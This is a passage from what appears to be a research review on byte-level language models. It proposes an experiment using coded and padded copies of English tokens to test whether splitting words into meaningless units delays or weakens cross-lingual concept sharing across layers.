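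While a model predicts the bytes inside a patch, it has to rely on the main network's result for the previous patch. Zheng and colleagues reduced this lag by updating that result at uncertain points within the patch. With fixed windows of 16 bytes, average accuracy on eight language tasks rose from 48.0% to 54.2%, about the same as the 54.1% for the model without patches. A drop in accuracy that seems to come from bad boundaries can therefore come from outdated information or too little computation.

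Because of this objection, final scores can't show how fragmentation affects concepts. The objection applies less to measurements inside one byte-level model, because all its languages pass through the same layers. But those languages still differ in script, grammar and training text.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Few researchers have looked inside byte-level models. Dang and colleagues studied grammar within each language, and Wang and colleagues studied English strings. Neither group compared translations layer by layer or looked for features active in several languages. Gaber and colleagues say that knowledge transfer between scripts in byte-level models is untested.

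A decisive experiment would change only the number of pieces per word, and the two copies of English that Gaber and colleagues used are a good starting point. Their vocabulary had 65,536 entries, and

$$65{,}536 = 256^2 = 16^4 = 4^8$$

Each token in the second copy could therefore be written as two units from an alphabet of 256, four units from an alphabet of 16, or eight units from an alphabet of 4. Like the bytes of a Burmese character, these units would have no meaning of their own. To link the copies, the most frequent 2% of tokens, which cover about half of the text, would stay whole and keep the same number in both copies. Gaber and colleagues found substantial transfer with this much overlap.

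| Second copy | Units per token | Does the model have to join units? | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tokens | 1 | No | The starting point |
| Coded tokens | 2, 4 or 8 | Yes | Fragmentation together with extra length |
| Padded tokens | 2, 4 or 8 | No | Extra length and computation alone |

In the padded version, blank units would come before each whole token. The sequence would match the coded version in length and computation, but the last unit alone would identify the token, so the model would not need to join units. All models should read the same text and have the same number of words in their context and parameters in their layers. Each version would need several training runs to measure random variation.

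At every layer, researchers would compare the state at a token's last unit with the state at the same token in the other copy. They could use MEXA's ranking method without averaging over the fragments. They would also count the features active in both copies, patch states between the copies, and use invented facts to measure how much knowledge transfers. If fragmentation causes delay, the delay should appear in the coded copies but not in the padded ones. Comparing models with 12, 24 and 48 layers would show whether the delay is a fixed number of layers. If fragmentation weakens concepts, transfer should stay lower even in the deepest model.

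The experiment should also vary how much text the second copy has, for example 50%, 5% and 0.5% of the total. This would show whether fragmentation does more harm when text is scarce. If the number of units made no difference at any of these levels, something other than the number of pieces would probably explain the weaker sharing in real languages.

Artificial codes have no morphemes or vowel signs, so real languages need a separate test. Converted models make such a test easier to run, because conversion takes less than 1% as much training as the original model. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) proposes retraining a converted model's boundaries while holding its predictions fixed. Doing this to Bwen-8B could remove the cuts inside Hindi written units. A control version would remove equally many cuts elsewhere, leaving both versions with the same number of patches.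 Researchers could then measure the similarity between Hindi and English at each layer of the two versions. Any difference would come from the placement of the cuts, though the inherited layers would need further training to make full use of the new patches.
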